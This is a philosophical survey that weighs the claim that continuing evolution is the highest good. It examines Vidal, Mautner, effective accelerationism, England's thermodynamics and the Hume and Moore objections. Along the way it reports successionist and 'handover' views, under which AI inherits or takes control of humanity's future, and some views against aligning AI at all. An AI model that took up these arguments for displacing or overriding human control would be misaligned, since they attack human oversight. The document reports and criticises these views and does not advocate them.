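# The continuation of evolution as the highest good, and artificial minds as humanity's successors

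## What does the view claim?

Transhumanism is a loose movement of people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, such as ageing, disease and the size of the brain. Some transhumanists, and some AI researchers who would not call themselves transhumanists, go further and hold that the evolution of life and mind is the most valuable process there is, and that the best thing humanity can do is create minds that surpass its own. A few add that it would be fine, or even good, if those minds then replaced humanity.

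The modern transhumanist movement has used evolutionary language from the start. In 1990 the philosopher Max More introduced "transhumanism" as the name of a deliberate philosophy. His definition, which he repeats in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, covers any outlook on life that seeks the "continuation and acceleration" of intelligent life's evolution beyond its human form and limits, using science and technology and guided by "life-promoting principles and values". More calls human nature "just one point along an evolutionary pathway".

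This is weaker than the view in the opening paragraph. More sets a goal without ranking it above every other good, and his mention of guiding values suggests that he would not. If the continuation of evolution were the highest good, it is hard to see what higher principles could guide it. More also treats progress as possible and desirable but not inevitable. Getting from his definition to the stronger view takes several further steps, which people often take all at once.

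### Four claims that travel together

The steps are these:

- The process claim: the continuation of open-ended evolution (evolution that keeps producing new kinds of adaptation without settling into a final state) is the highest final value, the thing most worth having for its own sake.
- The successor claim: humanity's highest role is to create minds that surpass it.
- The replacement claim: it would be acceptable or good if such minds took humanity's place.
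- The prediction: succession will happen anyway, whatever anyone thinks of it.

The claim that artificial minds are humanity's successors can be confused with the claim that they should replace humans. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has little left to do. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace humans. He may have meant that, but the post fits the successor claim on its own just as well, since a bootloader normally stays on the disk.

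A person can accept the process claim and reject the successor claim. A conservationist might think that nothing matters more than evolution continuing to produce new forms of life, and conclude that humanity's highest role is to stop driving species extinct and otherwise not interfere. She might see machine minds as a threat to the process. The philosopher Clément Vidal has built an ethics on the endless continuation of evolution, but the process claim by itself includes nothing about machines. To get from it to the successor claim, defenders need the further premise that created minds would continue evolution better than forests and reefs would, or at least that evolution needs such minds.

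The successor claim doesn't imply the replacement claim either, so the replacement claim needs its own argument. A teacher may think her highest calling is to train pupils who outdo her, without thinking that she ought to die when they do. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella holds both claims. David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarizes Faggella's view as being that humans are morally bound to create a superior species and then make way for it.

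Someone can also accept the replacement claim without believing the prediction. She might think it would be good if better minds inherited the Earth, but expect governments to forbid it or the technology to stall. She need not care about evolution either. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) says she overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear so long as something better replaced them. "Something better" could mean happier or wiser, and a person can want that without thinking about adaptation.

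Other people believe something like the prediction and hate it, and this combination matters most in practice. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they could not run without human participation. Once machines do the work more competitively, that dependence ends, and humans could permanently lose their influence without any AI staging a coup. Kulveit and colleagues call this a "substantial risk", and their forecast concerns the loss of influence more than the loss of the species. Still, they describe roughly the slide that enthusiasts welcome, and they call it an existential catastrophe. Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI lab who sees no way for humanity to avoid permanent disempowerment after superintelligence arrives, but who told her, "It's not my preferred outcome."

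The prediction is even in some tension with the claims about value. A reader on a transhumanist mailing list suggested deleting "continuation" from More's definition because evolution will continue regardless. More quoted the suggestion in his reply, *Re: Definitions for Transhumanism* (1998). The reader had a point, since nobody needs to seek what is bound to happen. If succession is certain, it is odd to call it humanity's highest role, because how humanity performs that role makes little difference. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who regards succession as both inevitable and welcome, needs a separate argument for each claim. The successor claim fits better with doubt about the prediction, because people have more reason to work for succession if it might fail.

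### Open-ended evolution

The phrase comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers try to build lifelike systems in software and chemistry. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) traces it to work published in 1991. Open-ended systems keep producing new and increasingly complex outcomes "without settling into equilibrium", in the wording of *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated communities of AI agents. An evolutionary algorithm that stops once it finds the best shape for an antenna is not open-ended. Life on Earth, by contrast, has been evolving for roughly four billion years with no clear sign of running out of new forms, and each big novelty tends to make room for others, as flight did for animals that hunt or pollinate in the air.

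López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) report in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* that researchers still don't fully agree on how to define open-ended evolution. Some think a steady supply of novelty is enough. Others reserve the term for systems whose complexity can grow without any limit fixed in advance, so they must also explain how to measure complexity across systems as different as bacteria and software.

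In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) distinguish four kinds of open-ended evolution. A system may keep generating interesting new entities and interactions, or it may keep getting better at evolving. It may go through repeated "major transitions", in which things that once reproduced separately fuse into a larger whole. Or the meanings of things within it may keep shifting, as the meanings of tags on a web service do. They present the list as provisional and admit that "interesting" makes the first kind vague and subjective.

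They could not drop the word, though, because one model they discuss, by the researcher Arend Hintze, produces new entities forever that are all statistically much the same. Each is novel in the way that a new random number is. Someone who believes that the continuation of open-ended evolution is the highest good presumably does not mean that kind of novelty. So the process claim is incomplete until its holder says which kind of novelty counts. One attempt at an objective test, in a study of patents, counts a new structure as interesting if a learning algorithm can detect it as statistically significant. That seems a reasonable way to find novelty, but it does not measure how much the novelty is worth.

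The patent study also shows why the idea appeals to people who think about AI. Packard and colleagues note that processes with this ongoing creativity need not be biological, or even Darwinian. If technology can be open-ended in the same sense as a rainforest, a civilisation of machines could count as continuing what life began. But evolution may not stay open-ended. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who introduced the idea of major transitions, thought that past transitions could easily not have happened and that there may be no more.

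### Valuing a process

A thing has instrumental value when it is good for what it leads to, and final value when it is good for its own sake. Money is the usual example of the first and happiness of the second. Philosophers often say "intrinsic" where this account says "final", but the two can differ. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) describes intrinsic value, in G. E. Moore's sense, as value that depends only on a thing's internal properties. The definition of final value has no such restriction. A person may treasure her grandmother's ring for its own sake while knowing that an exact copy would mean nothing to her. Someone might value evolution in the same way, partly for its long history, and then a new evolutionary process running on a computer would not automatically have the same value.

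Nearly everyone grants evolution some instrumental value, since it produced us. The process claim, that the continuation of evolution is the highest good, is much stronger. Suppose that evolution stops tomorrow, in both nature and culture. Every living species survives, and every person lives on in good health and enjoys the music and science that already exist, but nothing new ever appears. Someone who values evolution for its products would have little to object to, except that better products might have come later. On the process claim, however, this world has lost the most important thing in it. Many people would feel some loss, but probably fewer would trade away everyone's health to get the novelty back. Anyone who considers the continuation of evolution the highest good is committed to something like that trade.

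The process claim is unusual in treating the continuation of evolution as the highest good, but not in placing final value outside persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* notes that some people find final value in untouched wildernesses or in animal species. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) surveys a wide range of theories that extend it to nonhuman things, including artificial ones.

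A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal, which has moral status if there is some reason to avoid its suffering on its own account, regardless of the consequences for anyone else. A dog is a moral patient on most views, but a painting is not, because nothing can go well or badly for it, even if it is worth preserving for its own sake. Evolution seems more like the painting. It has no point of view, and nobody would wrong it by ending it, however much value might be lost. The minds that evolution or engineers produce, however, could be moral patients. According to More, transhumanists typically base moral status on a being's qualities, such as sentience, and not on its species, so a machine with the right qualities would have the same moral status as a human.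 But the process claim alone doesn't require the successors to be moral patients.

### Three futures, and handover

People who want minds greater than human ones can imagine quite different futures. One is transformation, in which humans change themselves through genetic engineering, implants or "uploading" (running a mind as software) until they are posthuman, with capacities so far beyond present ones that the word "human" no longer clearly fits. Another is displacement, in which engineers build new minds from scratch and those minds push humans out. The last is coexistence, in which humans go on living alongside whatever other minds exist. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett's position is close to coexistence. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he would be happy to give AIs a place in the legal system and "some control of the future", just as he would human children who did not share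 his exact values.

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), Torres distinguishes transforming humanity from displacing it. AI successionism is the current name for the view that AI should inherit the future even if humans die out. On Torres's account, its adherents want autonomous machines that displace humans "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Many other technologists, such as the investor Peter Thiel, reject that and want posthumans to be extensions of themselves, continuous with the human line. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel in 2025 whether the human race should survive, he hesitated for a long time and then said yes. He then said he wanted people to be able to "change your whole body", heart and mind included (Torres, 2025, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*).

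The distinction is useful, but it comes from Torres, who belonged to the movement for ten years, as they explain in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), and now campaigns against it. Torres calls both camps "pro-extinctionist", a label that many of those described would dispute. The movement's FAQ, on the site *What is Transhumanism?*, says that "posthuman" does not imply that no humans are left, and it calls reducing existential risk a top priority. Torres acknowledges that some people want posthumans without wanting humans gone, and calls this the "coexistence view", as opposed to the "replacement view". But Torres argues that coexistence would not last, because posthumans would have no use for ordinary humans and better uses for the resources that humans consume.

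That may be right, but it is a prediction about what posthumans would do, and someone who hopes for coexistence can be wrong about its prospects without favouring extinction. Torres has a stronger case when citing people who give ethical reasons for not keeping biological humans around, and attributes such reasons to the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others.

The boundary between transformation and displacement is also less sharp than Torres makes it. According to the FAQ, posthumans could be enhanced humans or uploads, but they could also be "completely synthetic artificial intelligences". And if everyone eventually chose to change, transformation might leave no humans even though nobody had been displaced.

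Handover means giving AI control over major decisions while humans continue to exist. It concerns who decides, whereas transformation, displacement and coexistence differ in who exists afterwards. Connor Williams, a critic, describes handoverism in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the direction of the species. A public dispute began in November 2026 over who in the AI companies favours this. Humans who coexist with AI might keep control, share it as Barnett proposes, or give it up, and transformed humans would face the same choice. Only displacement rules out handover, because it leaves no humans.

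The motives differ as well. The blogger Scott Alexander, as Teslo quotes him, would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, but only after people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that its goals matched what they want. Torres cites the journalist Sigal Samuel, who describes successionists as thinking it wrong even to try to align AI with human values. Someone who supports handover because they want a safe and comfortable future for people may have no sympathy with the process claim. An AI whose job was to keep humans safe might well conclude that open-ended evolution is too dangerous to allow.

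## Why would the continuation of evolution be the highest good?

Anyone who thinks the continuation of evolution is the highest good has to explain why the process matters more than any of its products. The fullest attempt is Clément Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a doctoral thesis on the meaning of life on a cosmic scale.

Vidal starts from survival, which writers on evolution and ethics often treat as the most basic value. He thinks this leaves two questions open: the survival of what, and for how long? His answers are the evolutionary process, and for ever. Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

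1. Nothing stays good for long unless something survives.
2. Every particular thing that people hope will survive, from a person or a species to the Sun, comes to an end.
3. A process that keeps producing new and better-adapted things can outlast all of them, because it doesn't depend on any one of them.
4. The highest good is whatever takes in the other things worth preserving and can last the longest.
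5. So the highest good is the infinite continuation of evolution.

Premises 1 to 3 are easy to accept. The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which there is no obvious reason to accept. A boulder can last longer than a marriage without being better than it. If survival matters because other good things depend on it, then the argument shows that the continuation of evolution has instrumental value, but not that it has final value.

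Vidal's best support for premise 4 is an appeal to impartiality. As people mature, he thinks, they care about wider and wider circles: family, nation, humanity, the living world, the cosmos. Stopping at any one circle seems arbitrary. This argument has some force, but impartiality widens the set of beings a person cares about, and evolution isn't a being. Someone could care equally about everyone who will ever live and still not mind whether new forms keep appearing, as long as there are just as many people and they are happy. Vidal needs a further reason to value the process that produces those beings, and he looks for it in three kinds of values.

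### Thermodynamic, evolutionary and developmental values

Vidal wants values general enough to apply before humans existed and after they are gone. He doesn't claim to deduce moral theorems from science. He answers the objection that facts alone cannot yield values by saying that everyone goes from facts to values anyway and should try to do it well.

His first kind of value comes from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Free energy is energy that can still do work, such as the energy in food or sunlight. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, and it rises as free energy turns into waste heat. Vidal borrows a rule from the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who in 1912 told people not to waste free energy and to make the best use of it. He also cites Robert Freitas, who argued that living beings should act so as to minimise the total entropy of the universe. (Strictly, nobody can reduce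 that total. Living things create order in one place by producing more disorder elsewhere, so the most they can do is slow the increase.)

Vidal likes these rules because they apply to anything that uses energy, whether human, machine or alien. According to figures he takes from a 1985 work by David Criswell, a person in a rich country uses about 20 kilowatts, while about four trillion times that much sunlight escapes into space for each person on Earth. Vidal concludes from the rules that it is right to go to the stars and use their energy for intelligent work. One difficulty is that destruction sometimes clears the way for something new, as the catastrophe that killed the dinosaurs did for mammals. Vidal accepts this and admits that people in a crisis can't easily tell whether it will lead to anything better.

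Evolutionary values concern how to survive. Vidal describes six trade-offs that living things face: egoism against altruism, stability against adaptability, specialising against generalising, exploring against exploiting what is already known, competing against cooperating, and having many offspring against investing in a few. His favourite example is Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, in which strategies repeatedly played each other in a game where each side could cooperate or cheat. Vidal finds it encouraging that the winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies whatever the other side did last. But he concedes that the six trade-offs supply means and not ends, because they only show how to adapt to any circumstances for any purpose.

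Vidal looks for ends in development, because a thing that develops has a direction. The psychologist Robert Kegan describes growing up as a series of stages, and at each stage a person gains some control over what used to control her. An older child, for example, can manage the impulses that controlled her when she was small. Vidal adds three later stages, in which a person identifies first with evolution as a whole, then with the universe, and finally with an endless series of universes that give rise to intelligence. He also applies the idea of development to societies, citing surveys that show a shift towards secular values and self-expression, and Steven Pinker's evidence that violence has declined.

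The extra stages are the weakest part of the case. Vidal himself says that no psychological research supports them. Placing his conclusion at the highest stage of maturity makes anyone who disagrees look less mature, but it is not an independent reason to think the conclusion is true.

Development also fits awkwardly with open-ended evolution, because an embryo stops developing when it reaches its adult form, and open-ended evolution has no final form. Vidal can answer that evolution still has a direction, towards more cooperation and complexity. Whether it reliably goes that way is a disputed factual question. Even if it does, Vidal has to say whether evolution is good because it produces cooperation and complexity, in which case those are the real values, or good regardless of what it produces.

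### Five kinds of immortality

Vidal applies his values to the wish to live forever, which he regards as central to human life. He describes five things a person might hope will continue, and finds fault with the first four.

| Kind of immortality | What goes on | The trouble with it, on Vidal's account |
|---|---|---|
| Spiritual | A soul, after the body dies | Nobody has any proof of an afterlife |
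| Individual | One person, whose ageing has stopped or whose mind runs as software | It would freeze variation and stall evolution |
| Creative | A person's works and ideas | Even Aristotle's have lasted only for millennia |
| Evolutionary | Life, through reproduction and change | The Sun will run out of fuel |
| Cosmological | Evolution, across an endless chain of universes | Each new universe needs energy from somewhere and must be able to produce another |

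He objects to individual immortality because people who never died would occupy room that better-adapted successors need. He thinks a wise person identifies with something larger and becomes ready to die. This may be good advice, but it mostly replaces the wish to go on living with a different wish. Vidal quotes Woody Allen, who wanted to achieve immortality by not dying rather than through his work, and it's hard to see how the continuation of evolution would console him.

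The same reasoning applies to humanity. Vidal borrows the image of a grapevine whose branches put down their own roots, so the vine keeps growing after the original trunk has rotted away. Humanity could be like that trunk. He sees no reason why humans should remain the most advanced species, but adds that this doesn't justify hastening their end. He therefore accepts the process claim and something close to the successor claim, but doesn't argue for replacing humanity.

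Evolution on Earth can't go on forever. The Sun will boil the oceans in about a billion years, and later the other stars will burn out. Vidal speculates that very advanced minds might learn to make new universes. A universe that couldn't produce another would only postpone the end, so the makers would want to be certain that every universe in the chain could produce the next. He considers checking this by simulation or formal proof, but suspects that the question is undecidable, meaning that no ordinary computation could settle it. In that case, even the most advanced minds might never know whether they had secured the highest good.

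The word "infinite" causes a further problem. If the highest good requires evolution to continue forever, then a trillion years of flourishing followed by extinction fails to achieve it, just as extinction next week would. Vidal surely doesn't think the two are equally bad. The natural fix is to say that longer is better, but then people can reasonably ask how much happiness or safety to give up for another thousand years of evolution.

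### Teilhard, Turchin and Joslyn, and Mautner

The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed that evolution has a destination. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he argued that matter grows more complex over time and that consciousness grows with it. He thought that human minds already form a layer of thought around the Earth and are becoming ever more closely linked. He expected them eventually to converge on what he called the Omega Point, a supreme unity of consciousness that he connected with Christ.

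Teilhard's argument has an advantage over Vidal's because it explains why evolution is worth continuing. He thought evolution leads to more consciousness and finally to union with God. But this makes evolution a means to the highest good rather than the highest good itself, and nothing more needs to evolve once the Omega Point is reached. Teilhard inspired many people who hold the process claim, but he probably didn't hold it himself. Vidal takes from him the idea that the cosmos might develop as an embryo does, but leaves open whether it does.

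Valentin Turchin and Cliff Joslyn worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *The Cybernetic Manifesto* (1989), they describe evolution as a series of "metasystem transitions", in which separate systems join and a new level of control emerges. Multicellular organisms and human societies both arose this way. They expect the next step to be "human super-beings", made up of people who communicate directly through their nervous systems. They think probably only a small part of humanity would join and come to control the universe, while the rest would live on as "human plankton".

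Turchin and Joslyn ask people to preserve the species and the ecosystem, and to maximise the potential for further integration and evolution. They don't present this as a result of science, because they hold that each person freely chooses her own supreme values. But by 1993, in a passage that Vidal quotes as a precedent, they and Francis Heylighen claimed to derive the ultimate good, which they identified with the continuation of evolution.

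Turchin and Joslyn reach the opposite conclusion from Vidal about death. They accept that older bodies had to make room for newer ones when evolution worked only through genes. But now that culture evolves too, they argue, the human brain is the source of new ideas, and its loss in death is "an evolutionary absurdity". The dispute is partly factual, because it depends on whether very old minds would keep having new ideas or get in the way of younger ones. But both sides want evolution to continue and still disagree about whether people should die, so the process claim gives less guidance than it first seems to.

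The chemist Michael Mautner's *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009) proposes that people should expand life through the universe. It measures the amount of life in kilogram-years, which is biomass added up over the time it exists. Mautner calculates that the carbon-rich asteroids could support about 6 × 10²⁰ kilograms of living matter, or 3 × 10³⁰ kilogram-years over the Sun's remaining five billion years. He also wants to send microbes to young solar systems, so that life would survive if it failed here.

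Mautner bases his argument on life's purpose. Organisms behave as if they were trying to survive and spread, and he says that things that are identical in every observable way are identical in fact. He concludes that survival and spreading really are life's purpose, and that humans share this purpose because they are part of life. But a forest fire also behaves as if it were trying to spread, and few people would say it has a purpose. Mautner could correctly reply that a fire doesn't reproduce complex molecular patterns as living things do, but then the value seems to lie in those patterns and not in the apparent purpose.

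Mautner also counts only organic life, in which genes and proteins reproduce each other, a restriction that AI successionists would reject. Humans may redesign themselves drastically, even with new kinds of amino acid, so long as that cycle continues. But he argues that biological life would end if robots replaced humans, so he insists that control must stay with biological brains that have an interest in keeping organic life going. Measuring life in kilogram-years, as he does, also has the odd consequence that a tonne of algae counts for as much as a tonne of people. Mautner says that humans may wish to maximise conscious life in particular, but his measure gives it no extra weight.

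### Effective accelerationism

The best-known recent argument appeals to physics. In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced a movement named effective accelerationism, or e/acc, as The New Atlantis reports in *Tech Strikes Back*. Jezos was the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Two months later he and a pseudonymous co-author published their reasoning, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). The main steps are these:

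1. Matter rearranges itself so as to extract energy from its surroundings, in a process called dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe therefore favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.
3. Life does this by replicating. Intelligence does it faster, by finding new resources within a lifetime, and markets do it for whole civilisations.
4. People should go along with this tendency, which Verdon and bayeslord call the "will of the universe", and speed it up.
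5. So people should build larger and more intelligent civilisations, and shouldn't insist that these remain biological.

Verdon and bayeslord say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biology. Verdon counts himself among the "post-humanists", who think consciousness will have to move to non-biological materials to reach the stars. The two also oppose heavy regulation of AI, relying on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that a population's average fitness rises faster the more fitness varies within it. They infer that societies should let people try as many things as possible. But variation helps a population because the failures die out while the others carry on. If a civilisation stakes itself on one experiment and it fails, there are no others to carry on.

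The first two steps rely on the work of the physicist Jeremy England. His most precise result about living things concerns the heat they must give off to copy themselves, and it is much narrower than the conclusions accelerationists draw from it.

### What England showed

At the level of molecules, anything that can happen can also happen in reverse. In principle, a bacterium could fall apart into the sugar, oxygen and other ingredients that went into it. The more heat a change releases at a given temperature, the less likely its reversal is relative to the change itself. If a change from one arrangement of molecules to another releases an amount of heat Q at temperature T, it is e^(Q/kT) times as probable as its reversal, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

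England extended this from single arrangements to whole organisms in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), the first version of a paper published in 2013. He imagined showing a microbiologist every possible arrangement of the atoms in a flask and asking how many live bacteria each one contained. This sorts the arrangements into groups, such as those with one bacterium and those with two. He then averaged over each group and found a lower limit on the entropy that copying produces, counting both the heat released and the change inside the system. The less likely the copying is to be reversed, the more entropy it has to produce.

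For a population of replicators the limit takes a simple form:

Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Δs is the entropy produced when a replicator copies itself, in units of k. Each replicator copies itself at rate g and turns back into its original ingredients at rate δ. If copying is a thousand times as fast as reversion, making each copy must produce at least ln 1,000, or about 7, units of entropy.

England estimated the least heat the bacterium *E. coli* could release when it divides, using a 20-minute division time and the roughly 600 years that the bonds in its proteins take to break by themselves. He concluded that the real bacterium releases less than three times that minimum. By a similar estimate, a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction that drives it supplies about 10. DNA lasts far longer, so copying it at the same speed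 would require at least 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the same reaction supplies.

These calculations are impressive for something as messy as a cell, but they give only the minimum heat it must release to replicate. England describes the underlying inequality as a precise statement of the second law of thermodynamics, the law that total entropy never falls.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, points out that turning back into ingredients is not the same as dying, since a dead bacterium leaves debris, not fresh sugar and oxygen. If δ stands for the rate at which *E. coli* actually die, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, the formula sets a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per copy. England estimates the real figure at about 330 billion, so a minimum that low rules out almost nothing.

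Using the death rate can also give a wrong answer. England assumed that a replicator reverts to its ingredients more slowly than it decays into waste, but Kolchinsky notes that for RNA this depends on the surrounding chemicals. With enough of one by-product in the solution, reversion can take about a minute per unit of the chain, while ordinary decay takes about four years. Kolchinsky also proves that no replicator can both multiply and revert to its ingredients at a steady rate per individual, as the simple formula assumes. The general inequality still holds, but it is not a universal law connecting heat with growth and death.

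Staying alive uses energy, as copying does. Saakian and Qian (2016) observe in *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III* that an organism gives off heat continuously, whether or not it reproduces.

### Does the universe favour intelligence?

The replication result doesn't support step 2 of the accelerationist argument. It sets a minimum on the heat a replicator must give off, but that doesn't mean giving off more heat makes replication more likely, just as a minimum toll of five pounds on a bridge doesn't make lorries that pay fifty more likely to cross. England's comparison of RNA and DNA even suggests the opposite, since DNA has the higher minimum and can't copy itself. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) lists three things that a replicator's growth rate depends on in England's account: the heat it gives off, the change in its internal entropy, and its durability.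 So a replicator can grow faster without giving off more heat, for instance by being less durable.

Dissipative adaptation, which England developed in later work, comes closer to what accelerationists need. Roughly, when an outside source keeps driving energy through matter, the matter may settle into arrangements it reached by absorbing and dissipating a lot of energy, because such changes are hard to undo. But this is a tendency that depends on the material, the energy source and the starting point. It isn't specific to living things, let alone intelligent ones.

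The second law of thermodynamics can't fill the gap, because it doesn't determine how fast entropy rises. A tank of petrol would produce a lot of entropy if it burned, but it can sit in a garage for years without burning.

Intelligence may not even dissipate more energy than lifeless matter. Vidal cites the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who found that the energy flowing through each unit of mass rises from physical systems to living ones and then to technology. A resting human body, for example, gives off over a watt per kilogram, several thousand times as much as the Sun. But a candle flame gives off far more per kilogram than a brain, and the Sun's total output is trillions of times that of all human activity. The Moon also turns a larger share of the sunlight that reaches it into heat than the Earth does, because the Earth's clouds and ice reflect so much.

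An intelligent civilisation might one day produce much more entropy by burning matter that would otherwise have lain undisturbed, but that wouldn't show that the universe is biased towards intelligence. Natural selection is a better candidate for a bias, because it does favour some forms over others. But it favours whatever leaves more descendants, and in many places that means using less energy.

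Even if the physics had come out as accelerationists want, their position would still clash with Vidal's. Ostwald and Freitas tell people to be thrifty with free energy, while the tendency that Verdon and bayeslord want to accelerate turns it into entropy as fast as possible. The supply within reach is finite, so anyone who wants evolution to last as long as it can has a reason to slow down. Verdon and bayeslord soften the conflict by changing a word. They say that matter converts free energy into entropy when they explain the physics, but that civilisations convert it "to utility" when they describe the movement's aims. Utility is a much better goal than entropy, but it is not part of thermodynamics.

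### What do these writers value?

Each of these arguments is about evolution, but they praise it for different things. There are at least five candidates for what makes it good:

- Survival, which is where Vidal and Mautner both begin. Bacteria have been extremely good at it.
- Complexity, such as the order that Freitas wants to create, or the higher levels of control in Turchin and Joslyn's account.
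- Energy use. Here the candidates split, since accelerationists want more of it and Ostwald wanted less waste.
- Intelligence, which Verdon and bayeslord want to see spread as widely as possible.
- Novelty, which is what makes evolution open-ended.

None of the five requires anyone to be conscious. Teilhard would have found this absurd, and Daniel Faggella makes consciousness one of his conditions for a worthy successor. Verdon and bayeslord tell readers not to worry about intelligent "zombies", arguing that minds without consciousness would be at a disadvantage, but they offer no evidence.

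On Earth the five have often gone together, which has made it easy to praise them all at once, but they may not always do so. Suppose engineers could build one artificial mind to run the solar system. It would capture all the Sun's light, understand more than all humans put together, and be the most complex object within light years. It would also correct every error in its own design and stop anything else from evolving, to prevent rivals. The alternative is a variety of simpler organisms and machines that would keep evolving into new kinds, but would use a tenth of the energy and quite possibly die out within a hundred million years.

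The single mind does better than the patchwork on survival, intelligence, energy use and probably complexity, but worse on novelty. Vidal might reply that a mind that never changes will sooner or later meet a threat it can't handle. He could be right, but he would then be defending novelty as a means to survival. Even if the single mind were safe for as long as the Sun shone, anyone who thinks open-ended evolution is the highest good would have to choose the patchwork. Someone who hesitates to choose it probably cares more about survival or intelligence than about evolution.

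## Does the argument smuggle in a value judgement?

Vidal, Mautner and the accelerationists all start from something that evolution does and end with something that people should do. Philosophers objected to this step long before anyone applied it to machines. In its shortest form it has two lines:

1. Evolution has produced X.
2. Therefore we should continue it.

X might be minds, cooperation or the human eye. Whatever it stands for, line 2 doesn't follow from line 1. Evolution has also produced the malaria parasite, and hardly anyone concludes that people should help it to produce more of the same. Readers who find the argument persuasive are probably adding two premises of their own:

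- X is good.
- Continuing evolution will bring about more X than anything else people could do.

With these additions the argument is respectable, at least for anyone who thinks people should bring about as much good as they can. But "X is good" is a value judgement, which biology can't establish. Even if we accept it, the expanded argument shows only that continuing evolution has instrumental value, as a means to X.

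The process claim is that the continuation of evolution is itself the highest good. An advocate can add that as a premise, but then she no longer needs line 1, because on that premise people should continue evolution whether or not it has ever produced anything they like. So the long histories of the cosmos that writers on this subject tend to begin with are either evidence for a more modest conclusion or not evidence at all.

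### Hume and Moore

David Hume described the general problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that in every moral system he had met, the author reasons for a while about what is the case, then suddenly starts making claims about what ought to be. Hume couldn't see how anyone could deduce the second kind of claim from the first, and he asked for a reason. Philosophers now call this the is-ought gap. No conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only say what is.

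The simple rule that an "ought" cannot follow from an "is" has exceptions. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior pointed out that from "tea-drinking is common in England" it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid, and its conclusion contains an "ought". But that conclusion gives nobody a reason to do anything, and an admirer of evolution wants one that people can act on.

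Facts still matter to ethics if Hume is right. A doctor who says "this drug will cure you, so you should take it" has left out the premise that the patient wants to get well, but this is harmless because everyone would grant that premise. The argument "evolution has produced minds, so we should continue it" also leaves out a premise, but in this case the missing premise is what people disagree about.

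Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), made a different objection, about what the word "good" means. He thought goodness was a simple quality that nobody could define in other terms, much as nobody can define yellow for a person who has never seen it. His best-known argument for this is the open-question argument. If "good" just meant "more evolved", asking "this is more evolved, but is it good?" would be as silly as asking "he is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" But a person can understand every word of the first question and still wonder about the answer, so "good" and "more evolved" can't mean the same thing. Moore thought the same argument worked against any other definition of "good".

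Moore called the mistake of defining "good" in this way the naturalistic fallacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he found it in hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham as well as in evolutionary ethics. People now often use the phrase for the cruder idea that whatever is natural is good. Moore thought that idea was mistaken too, but it isn't what he meant by the phrase.

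Writers often confuse the two objections, although Hume's concerns an inference and Moore's concerns a definition. Someone who defines "good" as "more evolved" can answer Hume, because her definition lets her validly argue that machines will be more evolved than humans and therefore better. Rebutting her requires Moore's objection that the two terms don't mean the same thing. Someone else might move from line 1 to line 2 without ever having thought about what "good" means, and then Hume's objection is enough.

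Neither objection applies to someone who openly says that evolution is good without claiming that this is true by definition or follows from biology. One of the Gifford Lectures, a Scottish series on religion and philosophy, distinguishes the claim that "obligatory" just means "evolved" from the claim that being more evolved is what makes an act obligatory. In the same way, "wrong" doesn't mean "causing needless pain", but causing needless pain may well be what makes many acts wrong. A claim about what makes acts obligatory or wrong can be coherent and still be false, so anyone who holds it has to argue for it.

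### Moore on Spencer

Moore's main example of evolutionary ethics was Herbert Spencer, perhaps the best known of the Victorian philosophers who applied evolution to morals. Spencer had argued that conduct becomes more evolved as people grow less warlike and more cooperative, and then announced that it gains "ethical sanction" to the same degree. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of his book, Moore replies that Spencer had tried to prove only that such conduct is more evolved, and had left out the most important step, showing that it is better. Moore infers that Spencer hadn't seen how much this step mattered.

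He doesn't go as far as saying that Spencer makes this mistake, and says the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau would be a clearer case. Elsewhere Spencer accepts that he needs a further premise, that life is pleasant on the whole. This makes him look like a hedonist who thinks that only pleasure is good for its own sake and that evolution is just a guide to finding it.

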